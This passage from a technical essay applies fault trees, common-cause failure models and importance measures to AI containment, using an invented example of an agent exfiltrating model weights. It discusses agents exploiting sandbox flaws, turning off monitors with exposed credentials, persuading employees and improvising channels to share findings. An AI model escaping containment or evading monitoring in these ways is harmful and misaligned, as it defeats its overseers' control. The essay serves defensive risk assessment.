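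The same algebra also shows what would be enough to keep the weights in. A minimal path set is a group of basic events, none of them redundant, whose joint absence guarantees that the top event does not happen. An analyst finds the path sets by swapping the AND and OR gates and reducing the tree again. The example has five: M alone, A with X, B with X, C with K, and E with K. To guarantee containment at the sandbox, for instance, the developer must eliminate both usable flaws and live connections left on by mistake.

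The length of a cut set is only a rough guide to its probability. ABKM has one event fewer than ABCEM, but both have a probability of 0.00006, because exposure of the administrator credential (K) is as unlikely as C and E both failing.

This becomes a practical problem in large trees. The number of minimal cut sets can grow exponentially with the number of basic events. If A and B in the example were replaced with 20 sandbox flaws and 10 routes to the internet, the four cut sets would become 402. Analysts often save computing time by keeping only the sets with one, two or perhaps three events. This works well for parts that fail about one time in a thousand, because each extra event makes a set a thousand times less likely. Software barriers facing a determined agent may fail far more often. In the example, only XKM would be kept, and it accounts for less than a third of the total.

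### Order, timing and missing causes

A cut set lists events but not when they happened. Suppose somebody exposes the administrator credential on Monday and revokes it on Tuesday, and on Wednesday an unmonitored agent finds that internet access is enabled. X, K and M have all occurred that week, but the weights are still in the store. Engineers can add a priority AND gate, whose output occurs only if the inputs happen in a given order. Vesely and colleagues wrote that this gate is seldom necessary in practice. It would probably be useful more often here, since an agent has to pass most barriers in sequence.

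A system can fail because events happen in the wrong order, even if none of its parts fails. Vesely and colleagues describe how the Confederate general Beauregard sent an officer a message and then two amended versions, each by a separate rider. All three riders arrived, but in the wrong order, and the battle went worse as a result. An instruction to halt an agent and a later one to restart it could cause similar trouble if they arrived in the wrong order.

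Timing is hard to represent for a related reason. Ruijters and Stoelinga explain that the simplest fault trees cover one fixed period in which each component either fails or does not. K's probability of 0.01, however, has to represent a condition that comes and goes. Suppose staff expose an administrator credential about once a year, scan for exposed credentials every week and immediately revoke any they find. An exposure then lasts half a week on average, so the chance that one is open at a random moment is about 1/104, or 0.01.

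That figure applies to an agent that looks only once. If monitoring misses an agent for a month, the agent may still be there when the next exposure occurs. The chance of a new exposure within the month is 1 − e^(−1/12), or about 0.08, which raises the probability of K to about 0.09 and makes the agent five times as likely to get the weights. The cut set is still XKM or ABKM, whether the agent looks once or stays for a month. Extensions such as dynamic fault trees can represent backup parts and changes in how a system operates, but they require more complicated calculations.

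A fault tree also covers only the faults that the analyst considers most credible, as Vesely and colleagues state explicitly, so its results do not account for any others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes this as a central difficulty for AI. Classical methods assume that engineers can specify most failure modes in advance, and that assumption does not hold for a general-purpose system in an open-ended environment.

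Other methods can find some of what a fault tree misses. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied three systems-safety methods to a coding agent inside an AI laboratory and identified hazardous scenarios that current frameworks do not address. The study treats control as lost when people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. That could happen because the agent makes changes faster than people can review them, even if there is no flaw, open route or exposed credential for a fault tree to list.

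An omitted event can add more to the probability of the top event than all the events in the tree combined. The example has no event for the agent persuading an employee to copy the weights, although Barrett and Baum had listed persuasion of a human gatekeeper as a way for containment to fail. If this happens in one attempt out of 1,000 and the monitoring, which covers the agent, does not detect the employee's action, the probability of the top event rises from 0.00031 to about 0.0013, more than four times as high. The tree also gains a cut set with a single event, so M is no longer in every cut set.

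## Barriers that fail together

The fault tree's total of 0.00031 comes from multiplying the probabilities of separate failures as if none of them made another more likely. This is probably the most common serious error in estimating how well a set of barriers works. Teams tend to test barriers one at a time, which gives them a separate probability for each, and they can multiply these without any further information. That may be one reason for the neglect of dependence that Touzet and colleagues noticed in published estimates.

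The error usually makes a system look safer than it is, as with the two backup pumps that shared a maintenance mistake. Each added barrier with the same fault makes the error larger, because it lowers the calculated chance of joint failure but not the real one. A general conclusion of reactor assessments is that common-cause failures (CCF) contribute significantly to the loss of safety systems, according to *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), an Idaho National Laboratory report for the NRC.

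Containment barriers can depend on one another because they share a component, such as a credential that opens two systems, a vendor whose software runs both the sandbox and its monitor, or a cloud account that hosts everything. They can also share a condition, such as a misconfigured test harness (the program that sets up each test and runs the agent in it). All the barriers also face the same agent, so an unusually skilled agent makes every barrier more likely to fail. Each kind of dependence needs a different correction to the calculated probability that the barriers fail together.

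### One credential, two barriers

An analyst who knows about a shared component can draw it in the fault tree. For digital controls in reactors, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that if one digital failure can disable several pieces of equipment, the assessment should model that link explicitly instead of using a statistical factor to account for it.

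The invented example already does this for the live internet connection (X) and the administrator credential (K), each of which defeats two barriers. But it assumes that monitoring fails independently of both. Suppose that K also controls the monitoring system, so an agent that holds it can switch the monitor off. The cut sets with K no longer need M, and the tree becomes

Top = (AB + X)(CEM + K)

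| Original cut set | Probability (invented) | Linked cut set | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCEM | 0.00006 | ABCEM | 0.00006 |
| ABKM | 0.00006 | ABK | 0.0003 |
| XCEM | 0.0001 | XCEM | 0.0001 |
| XKM | 0.0001 | XK | 0.0005 |
| Exact total | 0.00031 | Exact total | 0.00094 |

The total triples, and more than half of it comes from XK, the combination in which someone left the internet on and someone exposed a credential. At ten attempts a year, the weights now leave about once a century, compared with once every 320 years in the original tree. Under the limit of one sustained replication per 1,000 years, the developer can now tolerate only four attempts a year instead of 12.

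Better monitoring would not help much. A monitor that never failed would have kept the weights in under the original tree, but in the linked tree it would only reduce the total from 0.00094 to 0.00079, because an agent with K can turn it off.

Ordinary tests would probably miss the link, because K is exposed in only 1 attempt in 100 and the overall chance that monitoring fails to stop an agent rises only from 0.2 to 0.208. The effect is larger at the next stage, where the probability that an unstopped agent copies the weights rises from 0.0199 to 0.058. Listing which credentials open which systems would reveal the problem faster than testing the monitor.

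### The beta factor

Shared conditions are harder to draw, because the analyst may not know in advance what the shared cause will be. Nuclear analysts can still allow for such causes with the beta-factor model, one of several that Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe. Beta (β) is the fraction of a barrier's failures that come from a cause which disables the whole group. If each of three barriers fails with probability p, then

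P(all three fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]³

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers three separate failures that coincide. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1 (invented values), the result is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.0107. Multiplying the three failure probabilities together gives 0.001, which is too low by a factor of more than ten.

Almost all of the 0.0107 comes from the shared term, which adding more barriers of the same kind does not reduce. One barrier lets through 1 attempt in 10, and however many more the developer adds, the group will still let through at least 1 in 100. Getting below that requires finding and removing the shared causes.

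Shared conditions can affect more than one company. Bouke's audit of 22 incidents includes three in which the outside evaluator Irregular was testing models from Google, Anthropic and Meta. In all three, the environment had open egress and a test target that coincided with a real system. Someone comparing the developers' safety records might count three separate containment failures. The audit does not establish that one misconfiguration caused all three, but they are weaker evidence than three failures at unconnected sites would be.

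A single β is a crude summary because using it means assuming that a shared cause disables either every barrier in the group or none of them. It also doesn't identify the cause, so a developer can learn from it that there is a problem but not how to fix it.

### The agent's own skill

Suppose two barriers share no vendor, maintenance staff or credentials, and each has failed in 10% of tests. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance that both fail.

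Now suppose that one model in ten is strong and the rest are ordinary. Each barrier fails with probability 0.91 against a strong model and 0.01 against an ordinary one. The average is still 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1, which matches the tests. But the chance that both fail is

0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 0.083

or more than eight times the 0.01 from multiplication. (These numbers are invented too.) The reason is that the failure of one barrier is evidence about the agent. Of the agents that get past the first barrier, 91% are strong, and a strong agent will probably get past the second.

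The barriers really are independent once the analyst knows which kind of model they face. Against a strong model, 0.91 × 0.91 is the right calculation. The dependence comes from averaging over models that differ, and its size depends on how much they differ. For two barriers with the same failure probabilities,

P(both fail) = (average failure probability)² + variance

where the variance measures the spread of that probability across models. If the barriers failed with probability 0.28 against strong models and 0.08 against ordinary ones, the average would again be 0.1, but the chance of both failing would be only 0.0136. Multiplication would then be a tolerable approximation.

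Extra barriers help surprisingly little with the wide spread. The table compares the three calculations for barriers that each fail 10% of the time on average.

| Number of barriers | Independent | One-tenth of failures shared | Hidden skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0100 | 0.039 |

Hidden skill changes the running example much more than the linked credential did. This case returns to the original tree, but the events for the sandbox flaw (A), the store credential (C) and the limit on outgoing data (E) now each have probability 0.91 with strong models and 0.01 with the others. Monitoring (M) fails with probability 0.92 against strong models and 0.12 against the others, which keeps its average at 0.2. Every basic event has the same average probability as before, yet the total rises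 from 0.00031 to about 0.024, which means the weights would leave about once every four years.

Most of that comes from ABCEM, the longest cut set. In the original tree it was tied for the least likely because it requires five failures. Four of those failures now occur together whenever the agent is strong. An analyst who discards long cut sets to save computing time would therefore discard the largest contributor.

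The analyst can fix this by splitting the event tree by skill at the start, or by drawing a separate tree for each model. Both approaches require test results for the model in question, because an average over older and weaker models hides the cases that matter.

### How nuclear analysts estimate shared failures

No single reactor has enough common-cause failures to support an estimate, so the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory pool reports from all US commercial plants. Under the rules Ma and Kvarfordt give, an event counts only if two or more components in the same system at one plant fail or degrade within a short period from a single shared cause. Failures that start in equipment outside the components' boundary don't count.

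Analysts then calculate alpha factors, which are more flexible than β because they allow a cause to disable two components out of three. The factor for k components is

αₖ = (events in which exactly k components failed) / (all failure events)

If a record of three-pump groups contained 95 single failures, 4 double failures and 1 triple (invented counts), the factors would be 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. Real events are often less clear-cut. When three components degrade without failing, analysts may count the event as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double and 0.01 of a triple.

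The alpha factor pooled across all equipment for 1997 to 2015 is about 0.02 for both components failing in a group of two, and about 0.005 for all three failing in a group of three. Both are roughly half the values for 1991 to 2005. An alpha factor is a fraction of failure events, while β is a fraction of one component's failures, so 0.02 for a pair corresponds to a β of about 0.04.

Analysts start from those figures and adjust them towards each component's own record. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, plants reported about 340 independent failures and four common-cause events between 2006 and 2020. Adjusting for that record lowers the factor for a pair of pumps from 0.02 to about 0.011.

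The highest factor for a pair is about 0.15, for travelling screens, the moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. Extreme conditions can clog several screens at once because they stand in the same water. Ma and colleagues found that the starting values for environmental causes are two to three times the general values, while those for faults inside a component are about half the general values. This shared exposure may be the closest reactor parallel to hidden skill, since all of an agent's barriers have to contain the same agent.

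When Ma and Kvarfordt sorted past events by the defence that could have prevented them, better maintenance came first and diversity of equipment, procedures or manufacturers came fourth. Buying each barrier from a different vendor may therefore prevent fewer joint failures than maintaining the barriers better, even though shared design is the most common link between failures in the reactor data.

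Even this record has weaknesses. The original 2020 estimate for one type of turbine-driven pump included plants with only one such pump, which cannot have a common-cause failure of two. Their single failures increased the denominator and made shared failures look rare. After the analysts removed those plants, only five plants remained, with no relevant failures of any kind, and the factor rose from 0.006 back to the general value of 0.02. An AI developer could make the same mistake by including tests that had only one barrier.

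Better prevention of common-cause failures also leaves less data for estimating their probability. The plants had 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues warn that the field may need a new estimation method.

After a single failure, if inspectors find a deficiency that could have affected every redundant component in a system, the NRC also adjusts the probability of shared failure for the whole group. The NRC has found that this adjustment often contributes substantially to the assessed risk, but acknowledges that uncertainties in the method can sometimes exaggerate the potential for shared failure. In the beta-factor example, learning that one barrier has failed raises the chance that a second has failed from 0.1 to about 0.18. Similarly, a laboratory that finds one misconfigured sandbox has reason to distrust others built from the same template.

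### The missing record for AI

No comparable data exist for AI containment. Estimating an alpha factor requires counts of single failures as well as joint ones, which for containment means counting attempts where one barrier failed and the next one held. Those attempts seldom become public. Bouke found that the incident reports omit both the number of out-of-scope attempts before the successful one and the number that the environment blocked. Of 102 evaluations in the same audit, only 11 scored blocked attempts separately from successful ones.

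Incident reports alone would give a badly skewed estimate of how often barriers fail together. Eight of Bouke's 22 incidents involved an exposed or shared credential, and all eight also had open egress. This overlap is weak evidence of dependence, because 19 of the 22 incidents had open egress. An exposed credential inside a properly closed network would rarely produce an incident to report, so the list cannot be used to estimate how often the two weaknesses occur apart.

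A β value taken from nuclear reactors would be hard to defend, because it describes pumps and valves after decades of work on removing shared causes. Until developers record which barriers held and which failed in every attempt, an analyst can only try a range of assumed values. For three barriers that each fail 1 time in 10, a β of 0.02 gives a joint failure probability of 0.003, and a β of 0.5 gives 0.05. Even the lower result is three times the 0.001 obtained by multiplying the three failure probabilities together.

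### Agents that share what they find

Dependence between agents works differently. If N agents each escape with probability F, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − (1 − F)ᴺ

If 100 agents each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 63%. Bouke warns against assuming independence merely because the agents cannot communicate, since they may run the same model in the same environment on tasks of the same difficulty. Without independence, if each of N agents has a chance F of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes can lie anywhere from F to NF, capped at 1 (here, from 1% to 100%). At the low end, all the copies succeed or fail together, so an escape is rare but involves all 100.

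Communication also makes escape more likely, because agents can combine partial successes. Suppose escape requires a sandbox flaw and a credential, and each of 20 agents has a 5% chance of finding the flaw and a 5% chance of finding the credential, all independent (the numbers are invented). If the agents cannot share what they find, a single agent has to find both, and the chance that any of them does is about 5%. If they can share, one agent can find the flaw and another the credential, and the chance rises to 41%.

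Keeping agents apart is therefore also a barrier that can fail. In all seven multi-agent incidents in Bouke's audit, including the attack on Hugging Face, the agents improvised a channel that the environment was not meant to provide. Agents in other incidents used a dormant public wiki or file-hosting sites.

A simple model treats N agents that share findings as one agent with N times as many tries. Bouke regards this as a hypothesis to test, because sharing may also change how readily agents finish, stop or go out of bounds. A fair test would compare groups that can share with groups that cannot, with the same total number of tries for each. In the event tree, a group that shares findings counts as one attempt, and its branch probabilities must be those of the whole group. For the 20 agents above, the chance that at least one finds a sandbox flaw is 64%, although each agent alone has a 5%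 chance.

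## Ranking and sizing containment barriers with importance measures

A developer rarely has the time or money to strengthen every barrier at once, and importance measures can help it choose where to start. An importance measure is a number describing how much one basic event affects the probability of the top event. In the running example, the top event is the weights leaving the developer's control. Reactor engineers use several such measures, which often rank the same events differently.

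### Four measures

Let Q be the current probability of the top event, which is 0.00031 per attempt in the invented example. Q(1) is the probability of the top event if a particular basic event has happened, and Q(0) is its probability if that basic event cannot happen.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | Q(1) − Q(0) | How much does the total depend on whether the event happens? |
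| Risk achievement worth (RAW) | Q(1) / Q | How many times higher is the total once the event has happened? |
| Risk reduction worth (RRW) | Q / Q(0) | How many times lower would the total be if the event never happened? |
| Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) | (Q − Q(0)) / Q | What fraction of the total would disappear if the event never happened? |

Event K is the exposure of an administrator credential that both opens the weight store and lifts the limit on outgoing data. If K has happened, the agent only has to get online and evade monitoring, so Q(1) = 0.0785 × 0.2 = 0.0157. If K cannot happen, the agent also needs an exposed store credential and a failed limit, so Q(0) = 0.0785 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.000157. Birnbaum importance is the difference, about 0.0155. RAW is about 50, RRW is 2 and FV is 0.5.

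The mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed the oldest of these measures in 1969, according to Haugen and Rausand's *Importance of Basic Events*. He defined it as the rate at which the top event's probability changes with one basic event's probability when all the others stay constant. If the events are independent, this rate equals Q(1) − Q(0), where Q(1) is the top event's probability if the basic event is certain to occur and Q(0) is its probability if the basic event cannot occur.

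RAW and RRW came from reactor safety. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined them for the NRC to judge how much a reactor's containment and other safety functions reduce risk. It recommended RRW for choosing improvements and RAW for deciding what to maintain most carefully. *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) covered human actions as well as design features, which is useful for AI containment because an alarm may depend on an engineer's response.

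FV is named after the reliability engineers Jerry Fussell and William Vesely. It gives the same information as RRW, since FV = 1 − 1/RRW. Haugen and Rausand define FV slightly differently, as the chance that at least one cut set containing the event has occurred, given that the top event has occurred. Their definition also counts attempts in which another cut set would have released the weights anyway. For the live internet connection (X), their definition gives 0.64 instead of 0.62.

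### The example's scores

| Basic event | Probability (invented) | Birnbaum | RAW | RRW | FV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: exposed administrator credential | 0.01 | 0.0155 | 50.3 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| X: live internet left on by mistake | 0.05 | 0.0039 | 12.7 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| M: monitoring fails to stop the agent | 0.2 | 0.0016 | 5.0 | unlimited | 1.00 |
| C: exposed store credential | 0.1 | 0.0016 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
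| E: failed limit on outgoing data | 0.1 | 0.0016 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| A: usable sandbox flaw | 0.1 | 0.0011 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| B: open route from the sandbox host | 0.3 | 0.0004 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |

K ranks first by Birnbaum importance and RAW, but M ranks first by FV. Both results are correct, and they differ because each measures the effect of a different hypothetical change to the system.

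Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, shows that ranking by Birnbaum importance amounts to assuming that every probability changes by the same small amount, while ranking by FV amounts to assuming that each changes by the same proportion. If the developer can reduce any one probability by 0.01, doing so for K eliminates that event and halves the total, while doing so for M lowers its probability from 0.20 to 0.19 and the total by only 5%. If the developer can instead halve any one probability, halving M halves the total, but halving K reduces it by only a quarter.

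For an improvement programme, it is usually more realistic to assume proportional changes, because removing the last exposed credential is harder than catching one more of the 20 in 100 agents that monitoring misses. FV and RRW are therefore better guides to what to improve. By those measures, the developer should start with monitoring, then deal with live connections.

RAW suits decisions about what to protect. It is the risk while a barrier is down divided by the ordinary risk, so K's score of 50 means that a week with the administrator credential exposed carries as much risk as 50 ordinary weeks. A week with the internet left on is equivalent to about 13 ordinary weeks, and a week without monitoring to five. Staff who discover an exposed administrator credential therefore have good reason to pause the agents until somebody revokes it.

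### Why a rare failure can need a backup

Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, argue against the common practice of using FV and RAW together. The authors, who work at Finland's nuclear regulator, show that the two scores are tied to each other through the event's own probability q:

RAW ≈ 1 + FV × (1/q − 1)

For K this gives 1 + 0.4975 × 99, or about 50. An analyst who already knows q and FV therefore learns nothing from RAW. Laitonen and Niemelä prefer to plot each event's probability against its Birnbaum importance. The two numbers are independent and easy to interpret. The probability is how often the barrier fails, and the Birnbaum importance shows how little protection is left when it does. Multiplying them gives the amount by which the total would fall if the event never happened.

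Eliminating the exposed administrator credential (K) would help as much as eliminating the exposed store credential (C), because the product of probability and Birnbaum importance is 0.000155 for both. C happens ten times as often as K, but K's Birnbaum importance is ten times as high because K also removes the limit on outgoing data.

The developer could also deal with K by leaving the chance of exposure at 1 in 100 but removing the credential's power to lift the limit. The tree's "open the store and send the file" part would become (C + K)E, with a probability of 0.0109 instead of 0.0199. The total would fall from 0.00031 to 0.00017, about nine-tenths of the reduction that eliminating exposures altogether would achieve. Changing what a credential can do may be much easier than ensuring that nobody ever leaks it.

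FV and RAW can also be confusing after an improvement. In Laitonen and Niemelä's example, a pump, a valve and a pipe are connected in series, so the failure of any one stops the water. Adding a second pump and valve reduces the chance of system failure from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 47,000. The pipe's FV rises from 0.001 to 0.47 and its RAW from 99 to about 47,000, although the pipe is unchanged. Its Birnbaum importance correctly stays at 1 because the system still cannot work without it.

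The same thing happens in the containment example if the developer eliminates K. The total halves, but the store credential's FV rises from 0.50 to 1.00, even though the credential is as safe as before and its Birnbaum importance has barely changed. Someone comparing the two annual reports might wrongly think that its protection had deteriorated.

### When the credential also controls the monitor

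The scores change in the linked version of the tree, where an agent that holds K can switch the monitor off.

| Basic event | FV, original | FV, linked | Birnbaum, original | Birnbaum, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.0155 | 0.0783 |
| X | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.0039 | 0.0116 |
| M | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.0016 | 0.0008 |
| C and E (each) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| A | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.0011 | 0.0034 |
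| B | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.0004 | 0.0011 |

Monitoring falls from first place to joint last on FV. Halving its failures would now reduce the total by 8% instead of 50%, so a developer that relied on the original tree would spend its money on the wrong barrier. K's FV rises to 0.83 and its RAW to 83.

The live internet connection still has an FV of 0.62, but its Birnbaum importance triples because the barriers behind it are weaker. Each mistake with the internet setting is now about three times as likely to end with the weights leaving. Halving X still removes 31% of the total, but the total is now three times as large.

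The cheapest remedy may be to give the monitoring system a separate credential, which would restore the original tree and reduce the frequency of weights leaving from 0.0094 to 0.0031 a year. None of these scores directly identifies that option, because importance measures rank basic events and the link between a credential and a monitor is part of the tree's structure. An analyst has to find such options by changing the tree and recalculating.

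### How good does a barrier have to be?

Suppose a regulator will tolerate the weights leaving at most 0.0001 times a year (another invented limit). At ten attempts a year, the original tree gives 0.0031, so the developer needs a 31-fold reduction. RRW is the largest reduction possible from making one barrier perfect. No event except M has an RRW above 2.6, so monitoring is the only barrier that could meet the limit by itself.

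The required strength follows from a property that Laitonen and Niemelä also use. When the events are independent, the top event's probability is a straight-line function of any one basic event's probability:

Q = Q(0) + (Birnbaum importance) × q

With f attempts a year and a tolerated frequency T, the barrier is good enough if

q ≤ (T/f − Q(0)) / (Birnbaum importance)

For monitoring, T/f is 0.00001, Q(0) is zero and the Birnbaum importance is 0.00156, so q must be at most 0.0064. The monitor can therefore miss at most one agent in 156, compared with one in five at present. If Q(0) is larger than T/f, the formula gives a negative answer, so improving that barrier alone cannot be enough. This happens for X because, even if no live connections were left on by mistake, the weights would leave about 0.0012 times a year, which is 12 times the limit.

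A developer might try to reach a failure probability of 0.0064 with two monitors, either of which can stop the agent. If the monitors failed independently, each could miss up to 8% of agents, since 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. If a tenth of each monitor's failures came from a cause that disabled both, each could miss only about 4.6%.

Spreading the work over several barriers makes the target easier to meet. If the developer reduces both X and K tenfold, the monitor can miss one agent in 38 and still meet the target. These reductions are demanding, but an organisation can check its internet settings and revoke old credentials without outwitting a capable agent.

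Halving the rate of attempts halves the frequency of weights leaving, just as halving the monitor's failure probability does. Borgonovo warns against comparing the two by Birnbaum importance, because a rate of attempts is measured in events per year while a failure probability has no units. Comparing equal proportional changes avoids this problem. If the barriers were not improved, the developer would have to reduce attempts to about one every three years to meet the limit.

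In the linked version, better monitoring alone cannot meet the limit, because even a perfect monitor would leave a frequency of 0.0079 a year, 79 times too high. Eliminating K alone would also fall short, leaving 0.0016 a year. To meet the limit, the developer could eliminate K and let the monitor miss one agent in 78, or it could separate the monitor's credential and return to the target of one in 156.

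These targets hold only for the agent the tree describes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists a mismatch between safeguards and the deployed model's actual capabilities as a hazard. It recommends detecting the mismatch, then either upgrading the safeguards or restricting the model to what the existing ones can cover. Suppose a new model raises the chances of finding a sandbox flaw and a store credential from 0.1 to 0.3 each. The monitor's target tightens from 0.0064 to 0.0019, while monitoring also becomes harder. A developer that kept a monitor sized for the previous model would therefore miss the limit.

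### Barriers in groups

Real improvements often affect several basic events at once. A programme to find exposed credentials, for example, would probably reduce both C and K. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998), in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, warn that the importance of a group of components has no simple relationship to the importance of each component alone.

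In the example, K, C and E each have an FV of 0.50, so their individual scores do not show that eliminating C and K together achieves more than eliminating C and E together. Eliminating C and K would completely prevent the weights from leaving, so that pair has an FV of 1.00. Eliminating C and E achieves no more than eliminating one of them, because an agent needs both to use the ordinary route and the administrator credential would still work. That pair therefore has an FV of 0.50.

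One way to calculate a group's importance is to set all its events to "never happens" and solve the tree again. Haskin, Huang and colleagues (1994), in *Mean Importance Measures for Groups of Events in Fault Trees*, extended three measures to groups, including one based on risk reduction. Borgonovo explains that Birnbaum importance has no natural group version because it is a slope, which describes the effect of changing one probability while the others stay fixed.

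Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, proposed the differential importance measure (DIM) to deal with this. It assumes that all the probabilities change slightly and gives each event its share of the resulting change in the total:

DIMᵢ = (Bᵢ × dqᵢ) / (sum of B × dq over all basic events)

Here Bᵢ is the event's Birnbaum importance and dqᵢ is the small change in its probability. The DIMs of all the events add up to 1, and a group's DIM is the sum of its members' DIMs. If every probability changes by the same proportion, monitoring has a DIM of 0.26 in the original tree, X has 0.16, and K, C and E have 0.13 each. C and K therefore have a joint DIM of 0.26, so a credential programme ranks equal to monitoring.

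But C and E also have a joint DIM of 0.26. The equal values are right for small reductions, since cutting both probabilities in either pair by 1% lowers the total by about 1%. If the developer halves both probabilities instead, the total falls by 50% for C and K but only 37% for C and E. DIM is reliable for small adjustments, but the changes needed to meet a limit are often large. Recalculating the whole tree is safer for large changes, and it is quick with seven basic events.

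### Dependence and RAW

RAW is ambiguous when one failure is evidence about another. Borgonovo points out that if events are dependent, an analyst who assumes one has happened must also update the probabilities of the others.

The hidden-skill version of the example, in which one agent in ten is strong, shows how large the difference can be. If somebody disables the sandbox by accident, the mix of agents stays the same, and the probability that the weights leave rises by only about 10%, because the strong agents usually got through the sandbox anyway. If an agent finds a usable flaw in a working sandbox, there is a 91% chance that the agent is strong, so the probability that the weights leave is almost ten times the average. The original tree, which assumes independence, gives a RAW of 4.3 for both cases.

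An analyst should use the smaller number to estimate the value of keeping the sandbox running. After seeing an agent get through the sandbox, the analyst should switch to the larger number and trust the remaining barriers less.

### Costs, cut-offs and missing events

None of the four measures includes the cost of an improvement. Suppose a checklist that halves the number of live connections costs $10,000, and new monitoring that halves the number of missed agents costs $500,000 (both figures are invented). The monitoring reduces the risk more, but the checklist reduces it about 31 times as much per dollar. A developer can rank options by dividing the reduction in Q by the cost, as long as it recalculates after each purchase.

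*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, discusses further limitations. In some applications at the time, a component counted as highly significant if its FV was above 0.1, if its RAW was above 100, or if its FV was above 0.005 and its RAW above 2. Other plants used different thresholds. The committee said that nobody knew how these choices related to the frequency of core damage. The first set of thresholds would rate all seven events in the containment example as highly significant, because the lowest FV is 0.36. A plant model has many more events, so each one's share of the total tends to be smaller.

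The committee still considered importance measures useful, with an expert panel making the final classification. It wanted the panel to see results from alternative methods and to know how sensitive the scores were to the assumptions. In November 2004 the NRC adopted a rule on categorizing reactor equipment by safety significance.

One alternative in the letter is top event prevention analysis, which starts from combinations of working equipment that are enough to prevent the accident. Youngblood's *Applying risk models to formulation of safety cases* compares it with classification by importance measures, which he considers difficult to interpret. In the containment example, these combinations are the minimal path sets. One requires that neither A nor X occurs, so a developer relying on it should treat the sandbox as essential even though A ranks near the bottom of the table. This method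 is probably better for deciding which barriers a safety argument depends on, while importance measures are better for comparing improvements.

Events missing from the tree distort every score. The committee cited the incomplete treatment of fires and human performance as examples from reactors. In the earlier containment case, the agent persuades an employee to copy the weights, unmonitored, in 1 attempt out of 1,000. If this event were added to the tree, persuasion would account for 76% of the new total, and monitoring's FV would fall from 1.00 to 0.24. Leaving it out would also make the sizing calculation wrong. A monitor that missed only one agent in 156 would appear to meet the limit, but persuasion alone would release the weights 0.01 times a year, which is 100 times the limit.

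### Rankings when the inputs are uncertain

A ranking based on rough probabilities can be wrong even if the tree is complete. A simple way to test the ranking is to use the order-of-magnitude bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for AI. Suppose the analyst knows only that K's probability is within an order of magnitude of 0.01, between 0.001 and 0.1 (these numbers are invented, like the others in this example).

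| Probability of K | FV of K | FV of C and E (each) | FV of X | FV of M | Highest Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 1.00 | K |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.00 | K |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 1.00 | X |

M always ranks first on FV because it belongs to every cut set. X also keeps its score. The developer can therefore work on monitoring and live connections without first determining how often administrator credentials are exposed. It cannot yet decide between K and the store credential, because they swap ranks as K's probability changes.

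Haugen and Rausand suggest starting with rough estimates, calculating Birnbaum importance, and focusing data collection on the events with the highest scores. In the original example, an error of 0.01 in the probability of K changes the total by half, while the same error in B changes it by about 1%. Some inputs are also much more uncertain than others, so the analyst can multiply each event's Birnbaum importance by the width of its range. K's range is 0.099 wide, which corresponds to a spread of about 0.0015 in the total. If M could lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5, its spread would be about 0.0007. Better data on exposed administrator credentials would then be more useful than better data on monitoring, even though monitoring is the better barrier to improve.

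This test varies one input at a time and keeps the tree's structure fixed, so an analyst should also repeat it with different trees. The link between the administrator credential and the monitor moved M from first to joint last in the ranking without changing any of the seven probabilities.

### What AI research has ranked so far

Published work on loss of control tends to rank risks or conditions instead of containment barriers. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which 272 specialists from 37 countries prioritised AI risks, identified who is most vulnerable to them and assigned responsibility for addressing them. Such a ranking could help a government decide which dangers need attention, but would not help a laboratory choose between a better sandbox and a better monitor.

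*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), in which Stix and colleagues set out their grades of loss of control, leaves open which capabilities and propensities most increase the risk, and which combinations produce a risk greater than the sum of its parts. Importance measures could address both questions if there were a quantified tree to apply them to. Group calculations are especially relevant to the second, because pairs of events with the same individual scores can have very different combined effects.

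*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores 13 leading language models on several conditions for loss of control and multiplies the scores to estimate how close each model is to escaping human control. It finds that a capable model poses this risk only if its objectives also diverge from its operators' and it can act on them while control is weak. How well a model evades monitoring also affects how its capability leads to a failure of control.

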